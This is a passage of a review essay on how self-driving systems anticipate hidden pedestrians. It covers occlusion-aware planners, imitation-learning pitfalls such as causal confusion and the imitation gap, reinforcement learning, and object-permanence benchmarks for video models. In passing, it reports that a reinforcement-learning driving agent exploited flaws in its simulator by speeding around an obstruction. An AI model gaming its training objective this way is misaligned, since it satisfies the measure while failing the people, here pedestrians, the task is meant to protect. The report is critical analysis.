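| Method | Trials with a collision | Average time in trials without one |
|---|---|---|
| Reacts only to visible people | 82.2% | 6.5 s |
| Always slows to a fixed speed near the obstruction | 41.3% | 7.8 s |
| Learned by reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 4.2 s |
| Active-inference planner | 5.3% | 8.7 s |

The reinforcement-learning agent was about twice as fast as the planner because it had learned only one manoeuvre, driving quickly around the obstruction, and used it whenever the pedestrian appeared. This worked every time against a pedestrian who rushed out suddenly but often failed against the others. The result comes from only one trained agent, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they compared their planner with few alternatives. The planner also started with a built-in model of how a pedestrian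 might behave, whereas the agent had to learn everything by trial and error.

The results depended heavily on the initial probability of a pedestrian. When Chen and colleagues set it to zero, the planner collided in 75% of trials. At 0.2 the figure was 29.3%, and at 0.8 it was 5.3%, while the average passing time rose from 6.4 to 8.7 seconds. Seeing a ball should raise this probability. The researchers suggest that a VLM could set it from a cue such as a bus stopped at a crossing, but they set it by hand. They also describe no trials without a pedestrian, so their results don't measure how much time caution wastes when nobody is there, which is far more common.

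*Pedestrian Emergence Estimation and Occlusion-Aware Risk Assessment for Urban Autonomous Driving* (2021), by Koç, Yurtsever and colleagues, describes a simpler planner. It estimates this probability from five visible clues: the number of parked cars, the number of visible pedestrians, and the distances to the nearest parked car, the nearest visible pedestrian and the crossing. The planner multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. If the probability exceeds set thresholds, the car slows to a fraction of the speed limit.

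On a moderately crowded simulated street, this car finished 986 of 1,000 runs successfully. A car that drove at the 30 km/h limit finished 652, one that always drove at 20 km/h finished 916, and one that slowed to 10 km/h only near a crossing finished 856. All four yielded to pedestrians who were already on the road. The clue-based car also spent the least time in emergency braking. Its lead over the car that always drove at 20 km/h suggests that slowing in the right places works better than slowing everywhere. However, Koç and colleagues didn't report how long the runs took, so we can't tell how much time the caution added.

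### Logic for hidden objects

Suchan, Bhatt and Varadarajan offer a different kind of calculation, the combination of neural networks and logic described earlier, which researchers call neurosymbolic. Their 2019 paper *Out of Sight But Not Out of Mind* sets out the logical part, which relies on abduction, or reasoning from an observation to the event that best explains it.

When a tracked cyclist no longer matches anything the neural network detects, the program can infer that she is behind a car only if her outline overlapped the car's in the image. Among the explanations that satisfy its rules, the program selects the one with the closest matches and the fewest tracks that begin or end. The method implements object permanence by selecting, on this basis, the explanation that a single cyclist was briefly hidden. If one cyclist had vanished for good and another had appeared a moment later,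 one track would end and another would begin.

In a worked example, a turning car hides another car at time step 179. The program extends the hidden car's last observed motion to predict that it will reappear at step 202, and where in the image it will be. Another rule produces a warning if a hidden road user may soon reappear in front of the vehicle. Suchan and colleagues say that a controller could respond to this warning by slowing the vehicle.

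They tested the method on standard recorded-video datasets for object tracking, using KITTIMOD and MOT in 2019 and the newer MOT-2017 and MOT-2020 in the extended version. These recordings can be used to check whether the program tracks an object correctly, but not whether a car would slow in time. The rule about hiding also applies only to objects the program is already tracking, so it can't predict a child who hasn't yet come into view. In Butcher's *AI research combats problem of vanishing cyclists and pedestrians* (2021), Bhatt says the method leads to vehicles "learning to understand the world much like humans". This goes beyond the evidence, because the researchers themselves wrote the rules about hiding and reappearing.

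### Excessive caution and deadlock

The main objection to worst-case planning is that the car may hardly move. If someone could step out 2 metres ahead at any moment, a driver with a one-second reaction time could go no faster than 4 mph. Passing 200 metres of parked vans would take almost two minutes, compared with 22 seconds at 20 mph. A car that must never enter a possibly occupied area can get stuck completely if it would have to enter the area to see whether it is empty.

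In *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025) propose that the car accept a small, specified risk. They simulate many drives from different positions and speeds to estimate the probability of passing the hidden area without a collision. While driving, the car keeps its normal speed if this probability is high enough. Otherwise, it makes the smallest change that will bring the probability back up.

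They tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator, with pedestrians walking out from behind a parked truck. In one setting, a controller that braked whenever it detected any hidden risk had no collisions in 50 runs but took 55.5 seconds on average. The controller with a risk limit averaged 26.9 seconds and was safe in 98% of runs. A car that held a steady speed and braked only for visible pedestrians was also safe in every run, so this setting was not demanding. In the other two settings reported alongside it, the steady car was safe in 74% and 90% of runs, while the controller with a risk limit was safe in at least 98%.

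Tolerating some risk is a reasonable way to avoid deadlock, and drivers do it whenever they pass a parked van at more than walking pace. But the tolerance in these tests was 5% or 10% per crossing, which would be far too high for a real street. Fifty runs are also too few to check a stricter limit, because a system with a true collision rate of about 6% could plausibly complete all fifty without a collision.

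Van der Ploeg and colleagues instead discourage the car from approaching hidden areas without forbidding it. The car can then edge forward, which lets it see more and leaves fewer places where a hazard could be hidden. But the result depends on how the designers weigh progress against risk, and three scenes are too few to show that the car would never get stuck.

Assuming the worst does not guarantee safety either. Wang and colleagues also tested a planner based on reachable sets, and it collided in 6% to 18% of runs in the same three settings. They attribute some of these collisions to an inaccurate model of the car's own motion. Koç and colleagues argue more broadly that any safety proof of this kind depends on assumed limits to what other road users can do, and that these limits may be too cautious or unrealistic.

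### The assumptions that people supply

All of these methods depend on people to decide which hidden road users to consider and how they might move:

| Method | Hidden road users it considers | Their speed | How likely they are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Ploeg and colleagues | Vehicles in lanes, pedestrians from chosen areas | At most 0.84 m/s on foot | Not estimated |
| Wang and colleagues | Pedestrians behind a truck | 1 m/s | Arrival times drawn from a preset distribution |
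| Koç and colleagues | Pedestrians near parked cars or crossings | 1.5 m/s on average in the simulation | Five clues with hand-set weights |
| Chen and colleagues | One pedestrian behind a large vehicle | Top speeds of 4 to 8 m/s in the simulation | Set by hand |
| Suchan and colleagues | Road users already tracked | Last observed motion | Not estimated |

The top speeds in Chen and colleagues' simulation are at least four times the highest walking speed that van der Ploeg and colleagues allow. The two planners could therefore produce very different results for the same parked van, even if neither made a calculation error.

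None of these methods includes the ball. Koç and colleagues come closest, suggesting that future work use children playing football on the pavement as a clue. An engineer could add a rule that a ball raises the probability of a child, but would then need rules for ice-cream trucks, open car doors and every other relevant clue. Networks that predict hidden road users from recorded traffic might supply some of these probabilities instead. A planner could also act as a safeguard on an end-to-end driving system. In either case, the calculation can turn a probability into a suitable speed, but it can't establish that a ball should change the probability.

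## What demonstrations and trial and error can teach

For the planners described so far, a person has to specify that a ball matters. A network might learn this from recordings of people driving, from text and video, or from its own mistakes in a simulator. All three contain information about hidden hazards, but common training methods can lose much of it.

### Caution in recordings where nothing happens

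A network can learn caution from driving data that contains no accidents. Suppose a careful driver passes 2,000 parked vans in a year, slows by 2 mph beside each, and never meets anyone stepping out. Every pass is an example of the right response, and imitation learning trains the network to reproduce it. Human drivers also see roughly what a car's cameras record, so the images usually show why they slowed.

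Tesla relies on this kind of learning. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI work, argued for it in a post on X on 25 October 2025, according to Wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025). Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* quotes his claim that training on human data teaches a car "values that are aligned with what humans value". One of his examples is judging whether an animal intends to cross the road, which is hard to write as a rule. He said the fleet produces the equivalent of 500 years of driving data a day, from which software selects the most useful samples.

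The studies of human drivers weaken this argument, because most of the younger drivers in the Massachusetts simulator never looked past the parked truck. A network trained to match ordinary drivers would probably be only about as cautious as they are. Developers could train it only on careful drivers, but they would need a way to identify those drivers, and collisions with hidden pedestrians are too rare for crash records to help much.

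### Learning about balls from text and video

Balls in the road are much rarer than parked vans, so a network may have to learn elsewhere that a child might follow a ball. *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper* (Gunning, 2018), written for the US defence research programme that Mitchell criticised, proposed that a machine could learn common sense from experience, as a child does, or from reading the web. It also described training networks to predict the next event in unlabelled video, using the later frames as the right answer. To do this well, a network would have to learn what tends to follow a ball.

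Waymo uses knowledge from the web in its cars. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a vision-language model (VLM), trained using Google's Gemini, that works alongside a faster network combining camera, lidar and radar data. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, the lanes may be clear, but the VLM can signal that the car should take another route. A ball in the road is a similar case, since the only reason to slow down is that a child may follow it.

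The car has to act on this knowledge in time. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes VLMs as too slow for real-time control and too weak at judging space to drive by themselves. A slow model may have time to respond to a van that is visible for several seconds, but it may have only a second to respond to a ball that rolls out just ahead.

### Why sceptics doubt that data is enough

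Mitchell's objection would apply even if data were unlimited. In the essay republished by The Next Web, she argues that much of our core knowledge is unwritten and even unconscious, so no collection of text contains it all. Children start with basic concepts of objects, space and causes and test their theories by acting on the world, whereas the networks she describes start as blank slates and passively learn statistical patterns. She thinks a machine with common sense would need the right innate knowledge, the right learning architecture and a chance to "actively grow up in the world". She also quotes Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, who warns that people may assume a program that passes a test is as intelligent as a person who passes it.

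Brendan Dixon, writing for Mind Matters, goes further and claims that cars will do only what they learned from their training data, and that driving is too varied to fit into any dataset. To illustrate with invented numbers, 30 kinds of clue, 20 kinds of occluder, 10 road layouts and 5 conditions of light and weather make 30,000 combinations. If each scene contains two different clues, there are 435,000 combinations, and no fleet could record many dangerous examples of each.

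But a network doesn't need an example of every combination if it learns separately what a ball, a hedge and heavy rain each contribute to the danger. The main question is whether training produces this reusable knowledge, as Elluswamy's argument assumes, or only responses to familiar scenes, as Dixon's assumes.

### Where the developers disagree

Waymo doubts that a single network is enough. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, said in August 2026 that "pure end-to-end systems are not able to meet our safety bar" (Axios, *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). He explained that even the best models still make things up, and a car can't undo the consequences. Axios names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as the companies going further towards single networks. Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, argues in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created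 Autonomous Driving 2.0* that one large network has to generalise, because building a separate one for each application would overload the company.

The companies disagree less about learning than this suggests. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, published a week after Waymo's 2025 post, explains that Waymo also trains its networks together, so that errors in the planned path change what the earlier parts learn. Waymo's system is therefore end-to-end in the sense used here, though it has distinct parts. Waymo's main addition is separate software that checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. This check could stop a car from driving into a visible child, but a plan to drive past a ball at the speed limit breaks no law and hits nothing the sensors have detected. The check would help in that case only if it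 also accounted for hidden people.

Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, told Understanding AI that milliseconds matter when an object appears from behind a parked car. This is an argument for fast reactive braking. Given the stopping distances discussed earlier, such braking reduces the need to slow in advance but doesn't remove it.

### A small slowdown in a large average

Imitation learning usually minimises the average error over the recorded moments, and a rare slowdown contributes little to that average. Suppose the network outputs a speed, and the error is the squared difference from the driver's speed in mph. Suppose also that drivers slow by 2 mph when they are beside a van, which happens in 1 recorded moment in 100, and by 20 mph for a ball, which happens in 1 in 100,000.

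| What the network gets wrong | Squared error when it happens | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary mismatch of 1 mph at every moment | 1 | 1 |
| Ignoring vans | 4 | 0.04 |
| Ignoring balls | 400 | 0.004 |

Learning to slow for balls would improve the average by as much as reducing the ordinary mismatch from 1 mph to 0.998 mph. The average reflects only the size of an error in mph, not what the error could cause. A flexible network with enough examples would still eventually learn to slow for balls, because doing so always reduces the error a little, but with limited training it would learn about vans first.

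Developers can show the network rare scenes more often. If they made ball scenes 1,000 times as common, ignoring balls would contribute about 4 to the average, more than everything else in the table. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) describes a Waymo dataset built this way around safety-critical events that make up less than 0.03% of daily driving.

Filtering recorded driving data can also remove examples of drivers slowing for a hazard that might have appeared but didn't. *IGDrivSim* (Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues, 2024) started with 487,002 recorded scenes and kept 152,808, mainly by dropping those in which the car's path never crossed another object's path. This suited its study of interactions between road users. But the filter would also drop a recording in which a driver slowed beside a van and nobody appeared, unless the car's path happened to cross that of something else.

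### Copying the wrong cause

A network can also learn to respond to something that accompanies braking without causing it, which is called causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two identical networks, one that sees the road and the dashboard and one that sees only the road. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the first network can match the recordings well by braking when the light is on. When that network is driving, the light stays off until it brakes, so it doesn't brake.

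De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments. When they added a symbol showing the previous action to the video game Pong, the network matched unseen demonstrations better but played worse. They also report another team's driving results from the game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that received the car's past path predicted recorded driving better than one that did not, but it averaged 6.5 collisions when it drove, compared with 3.4 for the other network. The collision counts varied widely, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

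A network needs some memory to keep track of a cyclist hidden behind a van, but memory also reveals what the car was doing a moment ago. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes the resulting "copycat problem", in which the network repeats its previous action. Speed changes little from one moment to the next, so repeating the last action matches most of a recording. A copycat network would keep slowing once something had made it slow down, but it would rarely start to slow, and anticipating a hazard requires starting early.

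A network trained on demonstrations is more likely to rely on the brake light to predict braking when the camera can't see the hazard. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the hazard as a hidden common cause, which makes the driver brake and thereby turns on the light. If nothing else in the image explains the braking, the light is the best predictor available.

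De Haan and colleagues address this problem with experiments. They train one network to act on many different subsets of its inputs, then let it drive and keep the subsets that earn the most reward. Alternatively, they ask an expert what to do in the situations where the choice of subset most changes the network's action. For the ball, a developer could show a driver two copies of a street, one with a ball and one with a paper bag, and ask how fast to go in each. The driver's answers would separate the two causes without putting anyone in danger.

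### Leaving the demonstrated states

Even a network that copies demonstrations well makes occasional mistakes, and one mistake can put the car in a situation the demonstrators never entered. The network then has no examples to follow and is likely to make more mistakes, a problem researchers call compounding error.

Suppose a network makes ten decisions a second, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking it outside the demonstrated situations. Over a minute, it makes 600 decisions and has about a 45% chance of leaving those situations. If each departure affected only one decision, we would expect 0.6 bad decisions. If the network never recovered and every later decision were bad, we would expect about 149. Real networks should fall between these figures, depending on how well they recover.

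The drift could be slight. Every demonstrator might have passed a parked van at 28 mph with a metre to spare, while the network arrives at 33 mph and half a metre closer. It then has a worse view behind the van and less time to respond, and no recording shows how to correct this. One remedy, called DAgger, is to let the network drive, ask an expert what it should have done in the situations it reached, and add the answers to the training data.

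### A demonstrator who can see behind the van

Suppose a privileged expert, which knows where everyone is, approaches a van at 30 mph in 100 scenes. The scenes look identical to the learner's cameras, but one of them contains a hidden person. The expert stops in that scene and passes the van at 30 mph in the other 99. The learner receives 99 examples of passing at full speed and one example of a stop that its camera images don't explain.

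If training minimises squared error, the learner looks for the speed *v* that minimises

[99(*v* − 30)² + *v*²] / 100

The minimum is at *v* = 29.7 mph, so the learner passes all 100 vans at almost full speed, including the one with a person behind it.

Other methods train the network to give a probability to each possible action. If *q* is its probability of keeping full speed, training minimises

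−0.99 ln *q* − 0.01 ln(1 − *q*)

This gives *q* = 0.99. A car that takes the most likely action then passes every van at 30 mph. A car that chooses at random according to these probabilities stops once in 100 passes, whether or not someone is hidden there, so it would stop for a hidden person only about once in 10,000 passes.

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, prove the general result. Let *S* be the full situation, *f*(*S*) the part the learner can see, and *o* one particular view. The best the learner can do by imitation is

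π_learner(*o*) = E[π_expert(*S*) | *f*(*S*) = *o*]

A learner that imitates an expert learns the average of what the expert does across all the situations that look the same to the learner. More data makes its estimate of that average more accurate, but the average is the wrong action to take.

Suppose an expert limited to visible evidence passes the van at 20 mph, but slows to 8 mph if there is a ball in the road. Suppose also that a person is hidden in 33 of every 100 scenes with a ball, matching the chance of about one in three in the earlier example. The expert would slow to 8 mph in all 100 scenes because it can't see which ones hide a person.

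| Expert and training method | Speed past a van | Speed past a van with a ball |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged expert, squared error | 29.7 mph | 20.1 mph |
| Privileged expert, most likely action | 30 mph | 30 mph |
| Expert limited to visible evidence, either method | 20 mph | 8 mph |

The privileged expert's demonstrations still contain useful information. A network trained on them gives a 1% chance of stopping for the van alone and a 33% chance for the van with the ball, which are the correct probabilities that someone is hidden. Taking the most likely action discards this information, but a planner could use the two probabilities to choose suitable speeds.

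Nguyen and colleagues changed a privileged expert in the CARLA simulator so that it ignores road users outside the learner's camera view. The expert also brakes near visible hazards without waiting for a predicted collision, and drives more slowly at night and in heavy rain. Networks trained on its driving scored higher, although the expert drove no better. To teach anticipatory slowing, the expert must also be made to slow for a van that could be hiding someone. If it only ignores the hidden person, it will pass the van at full speed and brake when she appears, and the learner will copy that.

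A privileged expert also never demonstrates how to look for missing information. Grislain and colleagues trained a network to find a goal in a maze by copying an expert that knew where the goal was. The network could see only its immediate surroundings, but it never learned to search because the expert had never needed to. An expert that knows who is behind the van likewise has no reason to move out for a better view. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) handles this by adding prior assumptions about how much to penalise exploring, which brings back some of the human judgement that imitation was supposed to replace.

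Sometimes the hidden fact becomes clear later. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) shows that, under certain conditions, a learner that practises in the environment can then nearly match the expert's average performance over time. This is of little help when a van hides a hazard, because the hazard may become clear only one second before a collision.

### What trial and error adds

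Reinforcement learning can teach a car to slow down in anticipation without a demonstration. Suppose a simulated car receives a penalty for each second of delay and a much larger one for hitting someone. It tries passing a van at different speeds, and training favors the speed with the lowest average total penalty. The car needs no concept of a hidden person, because the average includes the passes on which someone stepped out from behind the van.

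But that rarely happens. In the earlier calculation, someone stepped out too close for braking to help once in ten million passes, so almost all runs of a simulator with realistic frequencies would include no such event. Designers can make these events 10,000 times as common, but the best speed past the van then falls from about 28 mph to 4 mph. They can correct for this by dividing the collision penalty by 10,000, since the calculation depends only on probability times harm.

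Someone has to decide how often a child follows the ball in the simulator. If the simulator contains no balls, the car gets no practice with them. If balls roll by and no child ever follows, it learns to ignore them, and if a child follows every ball, it learns to stop for all of them. Through trial and error, the car can learn a good response to the simulator's hazards, but it can't learn that real children chase balls. It can also learn to exploit flaws in the simulation, as the agent tested by Chen and colleagues did when it learned to speed around the obstruction.

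Simulators that generate scenes from learned patterns might include hazards that no designer listed. Waymo (2026) claims that its software masters complex scenarios in simulation long before meeting them on public roads. But a generator trained on recordings may leave out what the recordings rarely show. Waymo warns in its list of lessons that simulations can smooth over novel situations.

Many developers combine the two methods. Grislain and colleagues added a small penalty for collisions and for leaving the road to ordinary imitation:

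total loss = imitation loss + 0.05 × reinforcement-learning loss

The tests used recorded traffic and restricted what the car could see in several ways. The combination made driving modestly safer. With the full recorded scene available, the share of scenes with a collision fell from about 22% to 21%. The car braked hard when new information came into view, whereas the human drivers had slowed earlier and more smoothly. In this case, the penalties seem to have taught the car to brake better in reaction to hazards rather than to anticipate them.

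The order of training can matter too. Weihs and colleagues describe a puzzle in which one of several doors hides a prize and the others carry a penalty. An expert knows which door has the prize. A learner that doesn't know should instead work out the code to a separate, safe door. If it first copies the expert, it learns to guess among the risky doors and may never try the code. A car that has learned to pass vans at 30 mph may likewise have trouble discovering that it should pass them at 20, although a moderate change of speed is much easier to find by chance than a long code.

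Their solution is to copy the expert only where the learner can predict the expert's action, and to use rewards elsewhere. This would probably work poorly for the van. The learner correctly predicts full speed in 99 of the 100 scenes, so the method would likely keep copying the expert in those, even though all 100 should be handled the same way.

### Predictions an experiment could check

The arguments make different predictions about the same tests:

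| Claim | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings teach reusable caution | Replace the van with an unfamiliar occluder, and as a paired control use a flat trailer that hides nobody | The car slows for the occluder but not for the trailer |
| Networks learn only familiar scenes | Use the same test with occluders increasingly unlike those in training | Slowing fades quickly as the occluders become less familiar |
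| Text supplies the link from ball to child | Remove balls from the driving data, then compare networks with and without training on text | Only the network trained on text slows more for a ball than for a paper bag |
| Privileged experts hide the need for caution | Keep the network fixed and replace the expert with one that slows on visible evidence | The network starts to slow before anyone appears |
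| Reinforcement learning covers only simulated hazards | Leave one type of clue out of the simulator | The car slows for the other clues but not for that one |

Researchers would need to fix the amount of training data in advance, because otherwise an optimist could attribute almost any failure to too little data. A sceptic could likewise dismiss a success if the test used a ball, because so many people have written about children chasing balls that the network may have memorised the example. A dog lead stretched across the gap behind a van would be a better test. Few drivers have read a warning about one, but most could work out that there is a dog at one end and probably a person at the other.

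## Laboratory tests of object permanence in neural networks

Object permanence is the ability needed to keep track of a cyclist behind a van. Networks can learn some of it from ordinary video without being told what an object is. The best-known such network picked out the physically impossible video in 98% of simple computer-generated pairs, but it did little better than guessing on more realistic pairs. Experiments from 2026 suggest that a network can score well on such tests without reliably remembering hidden objects.

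### Measuring surprise

Because babies can't say whether they think a hidden toy still exists, psychologists show them two similar scenes, one of them physically impossible, and measure how long they look at each. Looking longer at the impossible scene suggests that it violated the baby's expectations, so researchers call this the violation-of-expectation method.

For a network, researchers replace looking time with prediction error, which they call surprise. The network receives a few frames of video and predicts the next *M* frames. Its surprise at time *t* is

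*S*(*t*) = ‖predicted next *M* frames − actual next *M* frames‖₁

where the double bars mean adding up the absolute differences. The researchers repeat this along the whole video and average the results. The network passes if the average is higher for the impossible video than for the possible one, so guessing earns 50%.

Suppose a ball rolls behind a screen. In the possible video it comes out the other side, and in the impossible one it never does. The videos are identical until the ball is due to reappear, so the network's prediction errors are too. Say the error is 0.56 at each of ten moments in both videos, except that in the impossible video it rises to 0.60 at the two moments when the ball should be in view. The network passes because its average error is higher for the impossible video (0.568) than for the possible one (0.560). A network that stops predicting the ball once it is hidden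 would fail, because its error would be higher in the possible video, when the ball reappears.

These figures are invented, but Garrido, Ballas and colleagues measured an average gap of almost exactly this size in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025). That gap was smaller than the ordinary variation between scenes, which is why the two videos have to match so closely.

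A network could still pass by finding every empty ending surprising. To prevent this, researchers use sets of four videos:

| | A ball comes out | No ball comes out |
|---|---|---|
| A ball went in | Possible | Impossible |
| Nothing went in | Impossible | Possible |

Each ending is possible in one video and impossible in another, so the network has to connect it with what happened earlier.

### From built-in objects to ordinary video

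*IntPhys* (2018) turned the method into a benchmark of simple computer-generated scenes. Researchers often discussed the benchmark but seldom tried to solve it. The 2023 survey *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* found only two proposed solutions.

Early models received a lot of help with objects. ADEPT (Smith and colleagues, 2019) combined a learned recogniser, which turns each frame into a rough list of objects, with a built-in physics simulator that predicts where those objects will go. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, point out that ADEPT is built to keep estimates of hidden objects. PLATO (Piloto and colleagues, 2022) learned its physical expectations from video, but it was given an outline of every object. It did better with object-based representations than without them.

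V-JEPA, a model developed at Meta, represents video without a list of objects. Its encoder turns video into representations, which are lists of numbers summarising what is in each patch of the image. During training, the researchers hide large blocks of a video, and the model's predictor has to fill in the representations of those blocks from what is still visible. Because V-JEPA predicts representations rather than pixels, it can ignore unpredictable fine detail.

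The main version learned from about two million videos, including ten-second clips of activities such as kayaking, short clips of hand movements such as throwing something, and about 15 years' worth of footage from online tutorials. Garrido and colleagues compared it with VideoMAEv2, which fills in missing pixels, with two vision-language models (VLMs), Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and with untrained networks. Because the VLMs answer in text, the researchers showed them both videos and asked which was impossible.

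V-JEPA chose correctly in 98% of pairs on IntPhys, 66% on a broader simulated benchmark called GRASP, and 62% on InfLevel-lab, which uses film of real objects. The other trained models did only slightly better than untrained networks. Garrido and colleagues then trained a smaller V-JEPA five times on the tutorials alone and scored each physical property separately:

| Property | Benchmark | V-JEPA | Untrained networks |
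|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | IntPhys | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| Object permanence | GRASP | 70.7% | 54.1% |
| Object permanence | InfLevel-lab | 72.1% | 52.5% |
| Continuity (objects do not jump in space or time) | IntPhys | 86.3% | 51.2% |
| Continuity | GRASP | 65.0% | 55.0% |
| Shape constancy | IntPhys | 83.7% | 51.7% |
| Support (objects fall when pushed off a platform) | GRASP | 98.1% | 58.4% |
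| Gravity | GRASP | 74.9% | 55.3% |
| Inertia | GRASP | 62.0% | 54.3% |

V-JEPA showed no reliable gain on colour constancy, solidity or collision in GRASP, or on gravity or solidity in InfLevel-lab. The researchers suggest that collisions are too rare in the training videos and too fast for the network's frame rate. The InfLevel-lab failures probably have more to do with memory, because those tests rely on an earlier clip that shows, for example, whether a cup has a bottom, and V-JEPA can process only three or four seconds of video at a time.

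For most of these tests, the researchers used whichever number of past frames gave the network its best score for each property, so the results show the best V-JEPA could do with the right setting. On IntPhys, where they had a way to avoid this choice, the main version did better than people recruited online. For object permanence, it chose wrongly in 0.3% of pairs, compared with 12.5% for people. Both did much worse when they had to judge one video at a time and the impossible event happened behind an occluder, with error rates of 28% for V-JEPA and 30% for people.

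### Harder scenes

V-JEPA had almost solved IntPhys, so Meta researchers built a harder benchmark. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,416 videos of about ten seconds each, with realistic lighting and backgrounds. Objects stay hidden for longer than in earlier benchmarks. In some videos, the camera's movement hides the objects, as when a person looks away and back. Drivers also see the road from a moving viewpoint.

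| Model | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | Permanence, fixed camera | Permanence, moving camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 63.5% | 67.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 59.6% | 57.4% |
| Cosmos, 4 billion parameters | 85.4% | 49.4% | 51.9% | 41.2% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4% | 53.8% | 63.5% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% | 64.4% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4o | Not reported | 53.8% | 59.6% | 58.8% |
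| People | Not reported | 96.4% | 100% | 99.3% |

Even these scores overstate the models' ability, because Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best run in each column. Selecting the best run can lift a model that is only guessing above 50%. They attribute much of V-JEPA's fall from 98% to 54% to the greater demand on memory. That is plausible, but the benchmark changed the scenery, the camera and the time out of sight together, so the scores can't be used to separate the effects of these changes.

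Newer VLMs have replaced GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the older models' results don't show what current models can do. In *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) still considered VLMs too unreliable to judge whether a video was consistent with object permanence, so they used human raters.

### What happens to the hidden object

Xie and Alanwar tested directly whether V-JEPA 2 keeps an object in its predictions while the object is hidden, which a score for a whole video does not show. They rendered pairs of scenes in which a ball moves into a region that they then hide from the network. In one scene the ball is still there, and in the other it has vanished. They then checked which scene the network's prediction for the hidden region resembled more.

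In one version of V-JEPA 2, the prediction was at first closer to the scene with the ball than to the scene without it in 92% of cases, but this fell to zero about 0.3 seconds later. In two other sizes of the network, the predictions stopped favouring the scene with the ball almost as quickly. The first version did better when the ball had stopped moving, but after half a second its prediction favoured the scene with the ball only 41% of the time. Copying the last visible image would have scored about 97%. A cyclist riding at 6 metres a second takes one second to pass behind a 6-metre van, so a memory this short would end before she reappeared.

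When a box closed over the ball and carried it away, a simple classifier could tell from the encoder's representation of the box that the ball was inside, with at least 91% accuracy for the next 3.5 seconds. But after the box had been closed for half a second, the same kind of classifier found the ball in the predictor's output in only 2% of scenes.

Xie and Alanwar qualify this result. A faint trace of the ball stayed in the prediction, and one of the three networks kept the ball in its prediction for 1.1 seconds when the researchers also hid most of the surrounding image, as in its original training. All the scenes were simple drawings from a single program, so the networks might do better with real video.

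Their training experiments give a stronger reason for caution about IntPhys. After 3,000 extra training steps on scenes with balls and boxes, the predictor kept the ball in the box every time, and its IntPhys score rose from 84.2% to 93.3%. But training on similar scenes without the box task raised the score to about 94%, and that network still usually lost a ball inside a closed box. A higher IntPhys score is therefore weak evidence of better memory for hidden objects.

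A network can also answer correctly by responding to parts of the image unrelated to the impossible event. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) marked where and when each impossible event became visible and measured surprise only there. On one set of continuity tests, this reduced the accuracy of a V-JEPA model trained on video from children's head cameras from about 80% to 54%, so most of its apparent success came from elsewhere in the image. A much larger V-JEPA model's accuracy rose from about 68% to 73% on the same tests. For another model, the two scoring methods disagreed on 43 of 150 pairs, but that model was right less than half the time with either method, so much of the disagreement may have been noise.

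Some tests called object permanence tests don't require a network to remember hidden objects. *LeWorldModel* (2026) reports that, in three simulated environments, its model showed higher surprise when an object jumped to a random place. A network could detect such a jump by tracking objects that stay in view.

### Asking video generators to continue the scene

Video generators, which produce new footage from a prompt or from earlier frames, make mistakes that are easy to see. Zhang and colleagues asked 14 of them to complete an animation, given its first half and a written description. In one test, three coloured balls roll into a tunnel in separate lanes. Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 produced a fourth ball at the exit. In another, a ball is hidden under one of three cups on a turntable, which then turns to carry it to the back. Seedance 2.5 turned the table correctly but then lifted the cup that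 had moved to the front.

Twenty people compared the results two at a time. Wan 3.0 Prime and MiniMax H3 led, each winning 78% of its comparisons, with ties counted as half a win. These rankings don't show how often any generator got a scene right, because a generator could win with the less bad of two failures, and the raters also judged natural motion and agreement with the description. Some systems were at a disadvantage because they can only repaint the frames they receive, and the important event came after those frames.

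Zhang and colleagues also trained their own generator on 1.5 million of these animations. Raters preferred it in 73% of comparisons, compared with 44% for the next-best of the systems that continue a video from its last frame. It ranked first of the 14 at keeping a row of objects unchanged behind a moving screen, but only eighth on collisions. The test scenes came from the same 150 scene-building programs as its training data, so the result shows that training helps with familiar kinds of scene but doesn't test performance on new kinds.

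### From a vanished ball to a hidden pedestrian

A network that passes a violation-of-expectation test has, at best, predicted the return of something it was shown. The test relies on impossible events, and an object emerging from behind a screen is impossible only if the video has already shown that nothing was there. Researchers can't test whether a network anticipates an unseen pedestrian in the same way, because someone might or might not step out from behind a parked van. A network could learn that objects don't appear from nowhere and still have no useful estimate of whether someone is behind the van.

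The tests also don't require the network to act on its prediction. Garrido and colleagues note that V-JEPA predicts only as an observer and can't take an action into account. V-JEPA 2's loss of the ball points to a risk for any car whose planner depends on such a prediction, because one part of a network can hold information that the next part barely uses. But Xie and Alanwar did not test the version of V-JEPA 2 built for planning, and a network trained on traffic might treat vans and cyclists differently from one trained largely on tutorials.

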